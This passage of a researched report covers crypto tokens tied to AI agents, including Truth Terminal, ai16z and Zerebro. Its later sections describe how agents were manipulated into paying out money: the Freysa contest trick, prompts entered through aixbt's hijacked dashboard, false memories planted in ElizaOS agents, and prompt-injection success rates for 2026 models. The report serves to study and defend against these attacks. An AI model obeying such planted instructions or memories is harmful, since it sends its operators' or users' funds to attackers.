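People then sent tokens to its wallet, since anyone can send tokens to a public address without permission. According to Dodge, scammers and fans made thousands of coins in the bot's honour and donated some of them to its wallet, hoping the attention would raise the price. The Substack newsletter amistrongeryet likewise describes people who kept sending it new memecoins in the hope of a promotional post. Giving away a few million tokens as advertising costs little when a person can create a billion of them for almost nothing.

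Published figures for the bot's wealth range from about $500,000 to $66 million. They refer to different dates and tokens, and sometimes to different wallets.

| Date | What the figure covers | Quoted value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2024 | The public Solana wallet | More than $500,000 | Blockworks |
| 15 October 2024 | 1.93 million GOAT, about $635,000, and some other memecoins | About $656,000 | Arkham |
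| Autumn 2024 | Tokens "allocated" to the bot | More than $1 million | Agnew |
| 23 January 2025 | Fartcoin left at one address after a large sale | More than $7.41 million | CryptoRank |
| No date given | Everything the AI "earned" | $66 million | MDZ |

The first three figures are easy to reconcile. GOAT made up about 97% of the wallet on 15 October, when its price was around $0.33. Once the price had risen by roughly half, the same tokens were worth more than a million dollars. Even at GOAT's highest price, 1.93 million tokens were worth only $2.6 million, so the much larger figures must include something else.

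Most of the difference was probably Fartcoin, another memecoin, which strangers launched and named after an Infinite Backrooms conversation in which Truth Terminal listed ideas for raising money. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reported that a different coin had become the wallet's largest. CryptoRank reports that a private sale in January 2025 removed 15 million Fartcoin and that the bot's latest address still held Fartcoin worth $7.41 million at $1.45 each. (CryptoRank gives this as 5.1 billion tokens, but at that price it would be 5.1 million.) These figures suggest that the bot had about 20 million Fartcoin before the sale.

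At $1.45 each, 20 million Fartcoin had a quoted value of $29 million. Earlier that January, Fartcoin's market capitalisation had reached $2.4 billion. If there were a billion tokens, the standard supply for a Pump.fun coin, each was then priced at about $2.40, and the same holding at $48 million. A figure of around $40 million for January 2025 is therefore plausible without any new donations or income. MDZ's $66 million would require about 27 million Fartcoin at $2.40 each, or large holdings of other coins, and the article gives no breakdown.

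These are all quoted values, and no one selling so large a holding could have counted on receiving them. A count of a Solana address also leaves out Andreessen's bitcoin, which is on another blockchain. The totals also risk including GOAT that Ayrey owned personally. He disclosed his holding in October 2024 and promised not to trade on what he knew about the project's inner workings, according to IQ.wiki (2024). His coins don't belong in the bot's total, but they matter because he approved the bot's posts, and a post that raised the price of GOAT also made him richer.

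GOAT's later fall suggests how much value the donations lost. The 1.93 million GOAT that Arkham counted was worth $635,000 in October 2024 and would be worth about $29,000 at the August 2026 price. The lower figure is not the current value of all the bot's wallets, because its managers bought more GOAT in 2025 and also held Fartcoin and presumably some cash from the sale. They have also changed addresses at least once, so calculating a current total would require a list of the addresses they now use.

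### The foundation and the campaign for legal rights

In October 2024, Ayrey said that he managed the wallet and meant to transfer it to a legal entity, according to IQ.wiki. At the end of that month, attackers took over his personal X account to promote a fake token. They did not get into the bot's wallets, but Solana Compass reports that the team moved the funds to new ones afterwards. Moving the funds required the private keys, so the team must have had them.

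On 23 January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation to hold Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that a review had found him legally responsible for both. He said the arrangement would set a "healthy precedent for all synthetic life", and that the aim for 2025 was to make the bot a "sovereign, independent entity". The foundation could hire staff, give grants and buy computing hardware.

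The same announcement contains the best evidence of who made the financial decisions. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) relays Ayrey's account, in which he and a finance committee discussed at the start of January how to manage the tokens without upsetting the market. They accepted an anonymous offer for part of the Fartcoin, on the condition that the buyer would not resell in a way that moved the price. They completed the sale at noon on 21 January and put part of the proceeds into GOAT, which they planned to hold for the long term. The 15 million Fartcoin were worth about $22 million at the market price, although the buyer may have paid less.

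This was by far the largest known transaction with the bot's money, and by Ayrey's account people handled every step. They may have consulted the model, but a committee that weighs a sale's effect on the market and negotiates with a buyer is managing an asset in the ordinary way. The choice of GOAT also raises a conflict of interest. If Ayrey still held GOAT of his own in January, the purchase supported the price of his coins too.

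It isn't clear how far the legal plan has progressed. ChainCatcher and Pandey describe the foundation as established, and Dodge adds that it lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. But according to Solana Compass, the project's official wiki still lists the "legal container" as in progress and legal personhood as a long-term goal. The foundation may exist in a provisional form, since ChainCatcher described the structure as a short-term solution.

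A foundation of this kind can give the bot's money some protection, for example from Ayrey's creditors or heirs, but it does not give the model any legal rights. The foundation would own the wallets, and its officers would sign the contracts. They could adopt a rule to follow the model's stated wishes, but people would still have to decide which of its many outputs counted as wishes. Ayrey would presumably be good at this because he has had a lot of practice choosing its posts. He has also said that Truth Terminal "reasons like a toddler", which supports giving it guardians more than giving it independence.

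Truth Terminal could not spend its money because people kept the key to its wallet, not because it lacked legal personhood. Keeping the key was sensible, given how easily strangers could influence the model. The holdings were not frozen, and Ayrey's committee sold millions of dollars' worth of them. MDZ, by contrast, describes an AI that has earned $66 million and cannot spend a cent because the world is not ready to let it.

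### Who held, approved, paid and could stop it

Ayrey held the key to Truth Terminal's wallet at first and later shared control with a committee and the foundation. He approved the posts, and he and the committee approved the large sale. The money came from one wealthy donor and many smaller ones, who mostly gave memecoins. Traders then raised the quoted value of those coins. Nobody is known to have paid the model for work.

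Less is known about who paid Truth Terminal's running costs. The account ran for weeks before Andreessen's grant, so Ayrey or a supporter must have covered the first costs. At one dollar an hour, a very low estimate for running an agent, the $50,000 grant could have paid for more than five years after that. But the grant and the tokens were gifts, so Truth Terminal was not self-funding even when its wallet could have paid for decades of computing.

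Ayrey could have stopped Truth Terminal by not posting its output, X could have suspended the account, and whoever rented out the server could have shut it down. Meta probably could not have stopped it, because Ayrey could run his own copy of the Llama model without Meta. This makes Truth Terminal slightly harder to stop than an agent that calls a commercial model over the internet, but the difference matters little in practice while every post depends on Ayrey.

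If Ayrey had disappeared in the autumn of 2024, the account would have stopped posting at once, long before any bill went unpaid. The tokens would have stayed at their address, but might have been lost for good if nobody else had the key. The foundation's officers could in principle appoint somebody else to choose the posts and pay for the server, which would make the project less dependent on Ayrey, though it would still depend on people.

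### Art project or early warning

Some commentators see Truth Terminal as a person's art project built around a persuasive text generator. brainwormsusa, a Substack newsletter, contrasts breathless headlines about an AI millionaire with a "more prosaic" reality of crypto donations to a chatbot that posts nonsense. amistrongeryet calls the episode a story about crypto. Ayrey promised an "artist statement" along with a research paper. His control over the posts, the keys and the sale supports this reading. So do the donors' motives, since people who send tokens to a popular account in the hope of a mention would probably do the same if a human comedian wrote the jokes.

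Others see this as the first case of a model's output bringing serious money into a wallet that people held for it. amistrongeryet quotes one writer who argued that people worried about AI had feared exactly this, a "highly goal-driven language model" that charms people into acting for it and giving it resources. Stone's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* summarises an essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar, who treats the case as a sign of an emerging economy of AI agents, with systemic risks. The sequence of events gives this view some support. The account posted the phrase "Goatseus Maximus" before anyone made the coin, and Andreessen made his offer after an exchange with the account. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, through "its humor and stickiness", to act on its behalf.

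GOAT also appealed to buyers partly because an AI had written the posts, or at least because they believed one had. Blockworks observed that investors could justify choosing GOAT over millions of other memecoins because AI agents had spent months laying the groundwork for it. This weakens the comparison with a human comedian, since the same jokes from a person might have attracted far less money.

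The second reading is therefore right that the model's text helped cause large transfers, but it goes too far in describing the model as goal-driven. The text does not show that the model was trying to get money, because Ayrey selected what reached the public, and a request for funds that he picked from many drafts reflects his taste as well as the model's tendencies. The model also failed at the one financial task it reportedly attempted alone, which was giving Andreessen a working address. A complete set of the drafts from July and October 2024, including the ones Ayrey rejected, would show whether the model kept returning to money without his help.

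## How tokens tied to AI agents raised money

A stranger launched a coin called GOAT around Truth Terminal's jokes, and the coin's quoted value passed $500 million in ten days, according to The Information. Truth Terminal's wallet held only a small share of it. About two weeks after GOAT appeared, developers began launching tokens for their own agents. A developer who launches a token can keep part of the supply and sell it to later buyers, so the people who run an agent can make money from its fame without donations.

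### The ai16z fund

Shaw Walters, a programmer in San Francisco, launched an investment fund called ai16z on 24 October 2024. The name played on a16z, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. The fund was on Daos.fun, a site where investors pay into a fund, receive tokens in return and let its manager trade with the money for a set period, which was a year for ai16z. Holders can sell their tokens to other traders or, if the fund does well, exchange them for part of its assets. Walters intended the manager to be "AI Marc", a language model that imitated Andreessen. AI Marc ran on Eliza, later renamed ElizaOS, a free framework for building agents that Walters and other programmers had developed.

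The launch of ai16z raised little. *ai16z Recap*, the project's own account of its first week, includes a post by a buyer, Elijah, who put in 80 SOL and received about 17% of the tokens. At that price the whole supply cost about 470 SOL, or roughly $80,000. Three days after the launch, The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) reported that the market capitalisation had briefly reached $96.6 million after Andreessen posted about the project. The fund held about $1 million in assets, so at the peak buyers were paying nearly $97 for each dollar in the fund.

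Even the $1 million was a quoted value. Most of it was degenai, a memecoin tied to Degen Spartan AI, another of Walters' agents, and the fund had received a large transfer of it. The recap gives the fund's fee as 8% of profits in one place and as a 1% management fee in another. In both versions, the fee went towards buying more degenai, which would support the price of the fund's main asset, a coin from the same developer.

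People managed the fund's money. Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported that humans did the trading on Daos.fun and that a human controlled the fund's private keys. (The $96 million that Protos gave as the fund's assets was its market capitalisation.) The project's own documents support Protos on the main point, and describe three phases: testing, simulated trading and live trading. In *Marc AIndreeson*, a copy of the project's documentation, AI Marc scores people's investment tips by simulating the trades, and holds no real tokens at first. People gained influence over the model if their tips would have made money or if they held more of the fund's token. Notes that ai16z (2024) published the day after the launch describe trading by the model itself as planned for "the near future".

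But the launch announcement, signed in AI Marc's name, promised that the fund would operate "with a high degree of autonomy" in its early stages. Some buyers evidently took this literally. Protos quotes one who celebrated the "First AI agent running a fund by itself". The Block's article also describes the bot as in charge of the fund, but then explains that its creator aims to have it trade.

The models had more freedom in what they wrote. According to the recap, a bot built on Eliza wrote and published posts every few hours without human input, except for repairs, whereas Ayrey chose each of Truth Terminal's posts. Walters told ChainCatcher that one of his bots had called memecoins scams and called him a fraud. He found this funny and still launched a fund.

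ai16z also called itself a DAO, a "decentralised autonomous organisation", in which token holders vote and software is supposed to carry out the result. Fortune (2026) reports a common criticism of DAOs, that voting is "theater" if one person owns most of the tokens. Elijah didn't own a majority, but he had 16% of ai16z in its first week. He then gave 11% of the supply to a fund for developers, kept in a wallet that requires several people's signatures. Allen and colleagues find that mainstream AI developers have yet to adopt this kind of governance in earnest.

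### Luna and Zerebro

Virtuals Protocol, a launch site on the Base blockchain, made the pairing of agent and token a standard product. Anyone who created an agent there also created a token for it, which traded against the site's own token, VIRTUAL, so demand for any agent's token also created demand for VIRTUAL. Luna, the site's best-known early agent, was an animated pop singer that posted on social media and sent small tips to people who responded. Unlike Truth Terminal's software, Luna's could make payments. But the tips were an expense, and Luna paid them in its own token, LUNA, so they had value only while other people wanted to buy it.

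Zerebro, an agent that posted on social media and released music, was promoted as having launched its own token. Blockworks' *Zerebro*, a sponsored article that the outlet says it did not verify, lists "self-launching" the token on Pump.fun as evidence of the agent's financial autonomy and puts the token's market capitalisation above $400 million. *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), a complaint seeking damages that a buyer filed in a federal court in New York, attributes the launch to Zerebro's founders, Jeffy Yu and Agustín Cortes. It alleges that the agent did not independently control any wallet and needed people to configure, script and supervise whatever it did.

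Public records can settle part of the dispute. The complaint cites the transaction that created the token on 25 October 2024, in which the creating wallet also bought 153,285,714 of the one billion tokens. The complaint calls the cost "effectively zero", but Pump.fun's pricing rule gives the exact amount. The program starts with a notional 30 SOL and 1,073 million tokens, and keeps the product of the two amounts constant at 32,190 million. After a buyer pays 5 SOL, it must hold 32,190 million ÷ 35, or about 919.7 million tokens, so the buyer receives the other 153.3 million. The creator therefore paid 5 SOL before fees, less than $1,000 at the time, for 15% of the supply. Further purchases brought the wallet's total to about 17%, which had a quoted value of $68 million when the market capitalisation was $400 million.

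The ledger can't show whether a person or a model's tool call sent that first transaction, but later transfers give better evidence of who benefited. According to the complaint, the creating wallet sent most of its tokens to four other wallets, one of which passed some on through a chain of wallets. Ten wallets at the end of one chain each received exactly 22,991 tokens in a single transaction, then traded heavily. To other traders, this would have looked like interest from ten independent people. The complaint traces more than $12 million from the whole network to exchanges, including Coinbase and Kraken, and to services that move funds between blockchains. Coinbase and Kraken require customers to identify themselves, so even if a model did fill in the launch form, people probably collected much of the money.

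Some of the complaint's other figures are weaker. Most of its $50 million estimate of the total taken is extrapolation. It also alleges that each of the ten wallets made about $200,000 in under two weeks. At a market capitalisation of $400 million, 22,991 tokens were worth about $9,200, so making $200,000 would require other money in the wallets or extraordinary trading. Yu and Cortes have publicly blamed each other, and Yu has said that some of the wallets belonged to hackers.

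### Gifts, allocations, fees and sales

Money reached these agents and their developers from four sources, which a single figure for an agent's "earnings" easily mixes together.

| Source | Example | Recorded size | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Elijah's 11% of ai16z for developers | About $10.6 million at the October 2024 peak price | A donor, then buyers for the donated tokens |
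| Allocation of the agent's own token | The Zerebro creator's 17% | $68 million quoted; more than $12 million allegedly moved out | New buyers at every sale |
| Trading fees | A creator's 0.3% on Pump.fun | $3,000 per $1 million traded | Continued trading, at rising or falling prices |
| Payment for a service | Zerebro's planned paid access to its models | None, according to the complaint | Customers who want the service |

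Allocations were by far the largest source of money on paper, which gave developers a reason to launch a token themselves rather than wait for a stranger to do it. This income ends once the developer has sold the allocated tokens, unless the project issues more.

Trading fees can last longer, but they shrink with the market. If a token's price falls by 99% and the same fraction of its supply is traded each day, the fees fall by 99% too. Pump.fun began sharing fees with creators only in 2025, after the first boom in agent tokens, so Zerebro's creator could not have relied on them at launch. Pump.fun itself is in a safer position because, as DePaul University's *Pulling Back the Curtain on Rug Pulls* points out, it keeps collecting fees even as one coin after another collapses.

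Payment for a service is the only source on the list that doesn't need anyone to buy a token in the hope of reselling it. Zerebro's founders promised a paid service, but the complaint alleges that they never opened it and that the project had no billing system or record of use. ElizaOS was a real product, but it was free. On this evidence, the token boom did not show that agents could find paying customers, which an agent would need to fund itself.

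### Quoted value and what a sale would bring

Token holders who want to cash out usually sell to a pool, a program that holds both tokens and dollars (or another currency) and trades with anyone. Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and $100,000. The price of a token is the dollars divided by the tokens, or $0.10. If an agent's wallet holds another 4,000,000 tokens, a website that multiplies tokens by price will show a balance of $400,000.

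Like Pump.fun's opening sale, the pool keeps the product of its two quantities constant. Here the product is 1,000,000 tokens × $100,000, or 100 billion. If the agent sells all its tokens, the pool will hold 5,000,000 tokens and must keep 100 billion ÷ 5,000,000, or $20,000. It pays out the other $80,000, before fees.

In general, let T be the tokens in the pool, D the dollars and s the number of tokens sold. The rule requires that

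(T + s) × (D − payout) = T × D

which rearranges to

payout = D × s / (T + s)

The fraction s / (T + s) is always less than one, so no sale, however large, can take out all of the pool's $100,000. The formula gives these results for different sales:

| Tokens sold | Quoted value | Payout before fees | Share of quoted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $990 | 99% |
| 250,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | 80% |
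| 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| 4,000,000 | $400,000 | $80,000 | 20% |

Small holders can therefore trust the quoted price as long as no large holder sells first. After the agent's sale, the price is $20,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or $0.004, which is 96% lower. Another holder's 100,000 tokens, worth $10,000 on paper before the sale, would now sell for about $392.

Selling slowly helps only if new buyers arrive between sales. Suppose the agent sells 1,000,000 tokens for $50,000, and new buyers then spend $50,000 on tokens from the pool, restoring it to where it started. If the agent repeats the sale three more times, with new buyers arriving before each one, it collects $200,000 in total, $150,000 of it from those buyers. The agent still gets only half of its $400,000 balance, and the last group of buyers holds tokens whose price has just dropped by 75%.

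The same effect applied to ai16z. Holders of its token could not all have sold at the quoted price, and the fund could not have sold all its degenai at the quoted price either.

### From $2.6 billion to a settlement

ai16z's token rose much further after its first week. In April 2026 a buyer in Spain sued Walters, his company Eliza Labs and others, and ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* summarises the complaint. It dates the peak to 2 January 2025, when the token traded at about $2.47. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* gives a slightly lower peak of $2.5 billion, and reports what was left in August 2026.

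| Date | Quoted value of all ai16z tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2024 | About $80,000, at the price Elijah paid | Calculated from *ai16z Recap* |
| 27 October 2024 | About $50 million, after a peak of $96.6 million | The Block |
| 2 January 2025 | More than $2.6 billion | ClaimDepot |
| March 2025 | About $200 million, after a 92% fall | Calculated from ClaimDepot |
| August 2025 | $100 million | The Defiant |
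| August 2026 | About $305,000 | The Defiant |

The last figure may cover only the original token, not the one that replaced it in late 2025. Either way, most of the fall came within three months of the peak. The Defiant describes ai16z as one of the biggest winners of the agent-token craze in late 2024 and says it fell along with other agent tokens and memecoins. GOAT's long decline fits that description, and *Beckwith v. Yu* describes a similar collapse for Zerebro.

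According to the complaint against Walters, large holders began selling the day after the peak, and by 11 January 2025 the most successful trader had made $39 million. That money had to come from other buyers. The complaint also identifies 3,945 wallets that lost money, which shows that losses were widespread. The share of traders who lost money can't be calculated from that figure, because it omits wallets that broke even or gained, and one person can have several wallets.

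The complaint makes two specific allegations about insiders. The first concerns November 2024, when Walters publicly said that the project would not create a new coin. He was allegedly preparing one, called ELIZA, and released it on 19 November. Its market capitalisation passed $80 million within an hour, while an older coin called eliza lost about 87% of its value. A wallet linked to one of the project's partners had allegedly sold just before Walters made his announcement.

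The second allegation concerns the token supply. In the project's first week, holders worried that somebody could create more tokens, and the recap assured them that Walters could not do so alone. Late in 2025, the project replaced ai16z's token with a new one, ELIZAOS, and raised the total from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. Holders would have kept their share of the supply if they had received ten new tokens for each old one. The complaint alleges that they received only six, or 60% of the new supply, so a person who had owned 1% of the old token would own 0.6% of the new one. The rest allegedly went to private investors, the team and entities that the defendants controlled.

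The suit also accused the project of advertising a fund governed by an independent AI agent while Walters and other insiders controlled it, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said he lacked the money to fight it. He settled by handing over the remaining treasury and other available funds, and announced that the foundation was closing. The settlement left the allegations unproven, but the project's early documents support the allegation about autonomy well, because they describe AI trading as a future plan. The allegations about insider sales and allocations depend on records that no court tested.

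### Tokens as crowdfunding for software

Defenders of these tokens say they can help programmers with unusual projects, who may have no access to venture capital, because anyone in the world can contribute a small amount within minutes. At a public discussion the day after ai16z's launch, participants argued that AI developers could now earn money from their work through tokens instead of seeking venture funding. If the code is open, backers can inspect what they are paying for. Elijah's donation was supposed to work this way, with developers receiving tokens gradually as they completed agreed work.

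ElizaOS is the best evidence for this view. Its public code repositories listed hundreds of contributors, although the complaint treats them as part of a "facade of legitimacy". People could use the software without buying the token, and the software outlasted the token's collapse. Zerebro is much weaker evidence. Its founders announced a similar framework, ZerePy, in November 2024 and linked to the code in December, but *Beckwith v. Yu* alleges that the repository contained little more than placeholder files.

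Very little of what buyers spend on a token has to reach the developers. In ordinary crowdfunding, a backer's $50 goes to the project, minus a fee, but $50 spent on a token that is already trading goes to whoever is selling it. The developers get money only if they collect a fee or sell tokens of their own, and each sale lowers the price for the remaining backers. ai16z's market capitalisation of $2.6 billion therefore did not mean that its developers had $2.6 billion to spend on software, and less than two years later its founder could not afford to defend a lawsuit.

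Prices also followed attention more closely than they followed the software. ai16z rose towards $100 million after a few jokes from Andreessen, although its AI manager could not yet trade. The Zerebro complaint alleges that in May 2025 Yu staged his own death and launched a memorial token. The token briefly reached about $100 million and then lost more than 99% of its value. Selling tokens is a poor way to choose which software to build, because a memorial token can be valued as highly as one tied to an agent framework.

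Token holders had no claim on the software either. When Walters abandoned the token, he wrote that he was "starting over, since I own the IP [intellectual property]". Token holders can still use the open code, as anyone can, but they have no special right to it or to whatever Walters later earns from it. He blamed a culture of gambling and complaints among token holders and said he would never let a token near Eliza again. He still plans to develop the framework but will now need another source of money.

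## How agents lost money to theft, persuasion and error

An agent that funds itself must also keep its money. Falling token prices wiped out most of the paper wealth of 2024, but some agents also lost money to theft, persuasion or error. Freysa, a chat agent, paid out a prize it had been instructed to guard. An intruder used an operator's control panel to make the agent aixbt send away ether. Lobstar Wilde gave all its tokens to a stranger by mistake. Trolls and automated buyers also exploited the agents in the Spore.fun experiment.

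### Freysa and the forbidden payout

Freysa's developers invited the public to persuade the agent to hand over its money. They opened the contest on 22 November 2024 with a prize of $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the project's code page. The agent's instructions forbade it to send the money, whatever anyone told it. Players paid in ether for each message. The first cost $10, and the price rose 0.78% with each message, up to $4,500. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 70% of the fees went into the prize.

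After 482 messages from 195 players, a user called p0pular.eth won $47,316.05. The programmer Simon Willison examined the site's code and, in *0xfreysa/agent*, reports the same numbers of messages and players, with a prize of around $45,000. Players paid a total of about $53,000 if calculated from the price rule, or $63,000 if calculated from the prize. Both totals exceed what the winner received, and the developers risked little beyond the starting $3,000.

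The agent had one tool for approving a payout and another for refusing it. The winner convinced the model that the approval tool was for accepting money, then offered a $100 donation. The model used the tool to accept the donation, and the program paid out the prize. The model had misunderstood what its action would do rather than decided to break its rule, so a more strongly worded rule would probably not have helped.

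The developers ran two more contests, and players won both. The prizes were $12,920.08 and $20,843.04, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, an interview with the agent that its developers arranged. A player won the second contest in much the same way as the first, even though the developers knew the trick by then. The third contest is weaker evidence, because players only had to get the agent to say "I love you", which is easier than getting it to break a rule about money.

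Only one of the 482 attempts succeeded, but it took the whole prize. Some of the messages may not have been serious attempts. ForkLog, a news site that covered the contest while it was running, reported that a timer started at the 150th message and that the last sender would get 10% of the prize if the timer ran out. Freysa also charged more than $400 a message by the end, whereas an agent that answers strangers on social media usually lets them try for free.

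### The intruder at aixbt's control panel

aixbt is an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets. On 18 March 2025 it lost about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) relays an account from its maintainer, who uses the name 0rxbt. Someone gained access to the agent's dashboard, the panel through which its operators controlled it, and entered prompts that made it send the ether. The team then paused the dashboard and replaced the wallet keys.

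If this account is right, the fault lay outside the model. An agent is supposed to follow instructions from its operator's panel, and this one had no obvious way to detect that somebody else was typing them. Even a model that resisted every trick on social media would probably have sent the money. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) gives the same explanation, but it is an AI-generated summary for an incident database, so it doesn't independently confirm what 0rxbt said.

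The operators' access both allowed the theft and let them respond to it. An agent without a control panel would not have this weakness, but nobody could pause it or move its remaining money after a theft by some other route.

### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched the agent Lobstar Wilde on 20 February 2026 and gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that he wanted it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers soon created a coin called LOBSTAR, sent the agent 5% of the supply and directed the creator's trading fees to its wallet. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin and gave it to people who begged from it on X.

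On 22 February, a user asked for 4 SOL, a little over $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him about 52 million tokens, its entire holding of the coin.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) found no sign of an attack. By his account, a tool name of more than 200 characters had crashed the agent's session, and the agent did nothing for over six hours until he noticed. He started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it learned of its habit of tipping beggars, but not that it already owned 5% of the coin, which it had never recorded in its notes. It bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance only afterwards, and assumed the whole balance was what it had just bought.

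MEXC's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde may have "gifted" $250,000* (2026) repeats another theory, that the agent misread a number and sent 52,439,000 tokens instead of 52,439. Pash's explanation fits better because the transfer emptied the agent's holding, which a slip of three decimal places would do only by coincidence. Pash could also read the agent's logs, although nobody else is known to have checked them.

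Pash valued the lost tokens at about $450,000 and SolanaFloor at $441,000, but the agent, in a post quoted by ForkLog, valued them at "a quarter million dollars". The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, between 9% and 16% of those values. If he sold to a single pool that kept the product of the quantities of its two tokens constant, the pool held less than $50,000. The agent couldn't have sold its tokens for much more at that moment, so $40,000 is a better estimate of the loss than $450,000.

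The mistake then attracted traders. SolanaFloor reports $42 million of trading in 24 hours, and Pash says that fees raised the wallet's balance above $300,000 by the end of the day. At a creator's share of 0.3%, the rate on Pump.fun in 2025, the creator would receive $126,000 from that much trading. A large rise is therefore plausible, but Pash gives no breakdown. An agent can't rely on such a recovery, because the same mistake will be less novel next time.

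### False memories planted on purpose

Lobstar Wilde made its mistake because its record of its own past was incomplete. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could deliberately exploit an agent's trust in its records. They began by connecting an agent built on ElizaOS, the framework from the ai16z project, to X and an Ethereum wallet. A simple request from a stranger on X made the agent send 0.001 ether, first on a test network and then with real money. Telling the model to treat outside posts as information rather than instructions stopped this.

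That warning did not protect the memory that the agent shared across platforms. The researchers planted a false record in it through the chat service Discord. When a user then made ordinary payment requests on X, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address.

Patlan and colleagues then built a larger test with 135 multi-step tasks, such as trading, transferring tokens and voting. They ran 564 attacks on agents built on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They tested attacks placed in outside content that the agent read during the task and attacks placed directly in the agent's memory. They repeated everything with three sets of instructions, two of which urged caution.

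Sonnet 3.7 resisted the attacks best. Averaged over the three sets of instructions, attacks in outside content succeeded against it only about 1% of the time, but planted memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. The 55.1% figure applies only once the false memory is in place, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could plant one. Even so, a model can be very good at rejecting a suspicious suggestion on a web page and still follow the same suggestion when it appears in its own history.

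Further training helped much more than warnings did. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on examples of these attacks, and the success rate of planted memories fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. The test covered only 31 single-step tasks, so it is unclear how well the protection would work on longer tasks or against unfamiliar attacks.

### Whether 2026 models are harder to mislead

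Models have improved a lot since those experiments, at least at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, by the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes results that Anthropic published in July 2026 on the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
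|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that the security firm Gray Swan ran the test, and that the previous Opus model, 4.8, had scored 5.5%. In Anthropic's separate test of agents that use a web browser, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but they also show large differences between models. An operator who chooses a cheaper model may therefore get an agent that is easier to rob.

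A low attack success rate can still be too high for an agent that anyone can contact. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 2.0% risk over 15 attempts would become a 48% risk over 482, the number of messages in the Freysa contest. This calculation probably overstates the danger, because some attacks keep failing however often they are repeated. VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt on Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the measured rate was 78.6%. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence of safety in another.

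None of these results covers planted memories or ordinary mistakes like Lobstar Wilde's. In 2025, Sonnet 3.7 resisted nearly all attacks in outside content, but planted memories still misled it more than half the time, so the new scores don't show whether 2026 models have overcome that weakness.

Tests closer to financial work are less reassuring. *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (2025) compared 17 models on questions about cryptocurrency markets, where false information is common. The best model answered 67.4% correctly with tools, compared with 80% for people, but those models are now at least a year old. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026), a study of safeguards for agents' wallets, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on whether to allow or refuse transactions that an agent had proposed. In some of the attacks, the attacker changed something on the blockchain between the review and the payment,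 such as the fee that a token charged. The model was more likely to approve these attacks after seeing a simulation in which the transaction looked harmless. The simulation was accurate at the time, so a model that is good at spotting deceptive text could still miss such an attack.

Schneier writes that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general but is getting much easier to block in specific cases. On the current evidence, a careful operator can greatly reduce the chance of a successful attack, but shouldn't let the agent's survival depend on every attack failing.

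### Why irreversible payments make errors worse

A bank can sometimes recover money after a mistaken or fraudulent payment, but normally nobody can reverse a payment on a blockchain, so the sender can only ask for the money back. A stablecoin's issuer might freeze the tokens in time, but ether has no issuer. The recipient of Lobstar Wilde's payment sold everything in about fifteen minutes.

These losses are especially serious for an agent with no sponsor. A person who loses $1,000 to a fraudster still has a salary, and Lobstar Wilde still had Pash to support it. The invented market-summary agent described earlier made a surplus of $15 in a good week, so it would need 67 good weeks to replace a stolen $1,000. If the theft emptied its wallet, it could not pay for the next week's computing and so could not earn the money back.

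Speed adds to the problem. An agent can misunderstand a request, sign a payment and start the next task within seconds, long before anyone reads its log. An attacker can also repeat a method that works, on the same agent or on others built from the same kit.

### What spending caps and human approval change

The usual response is to limit what an agent can spend and to have a person approve anything unusual. Several commercial wallets now offer such limits. These controls would have reduced some of the losses. A wallet that blocked any payment above $500 without approval would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift, if it priced the tokens correctly. A cap may not have helped aixbt, because an intruder with the operator's access might have been able to raise it.

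It matters whether the wallet enforces the rule or the operator only tells the model to follow it. Patlan and colleagues gave the model three sets of instructions, one of which told it to ask for confirmation before any transaction. The table gives the results for trading tasks.

| Model and instructions | Normal tasks completed, out of 78 | Planted memories that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard | 68 | 96% |
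| GPT-4o, ask first | 11 | 44% |
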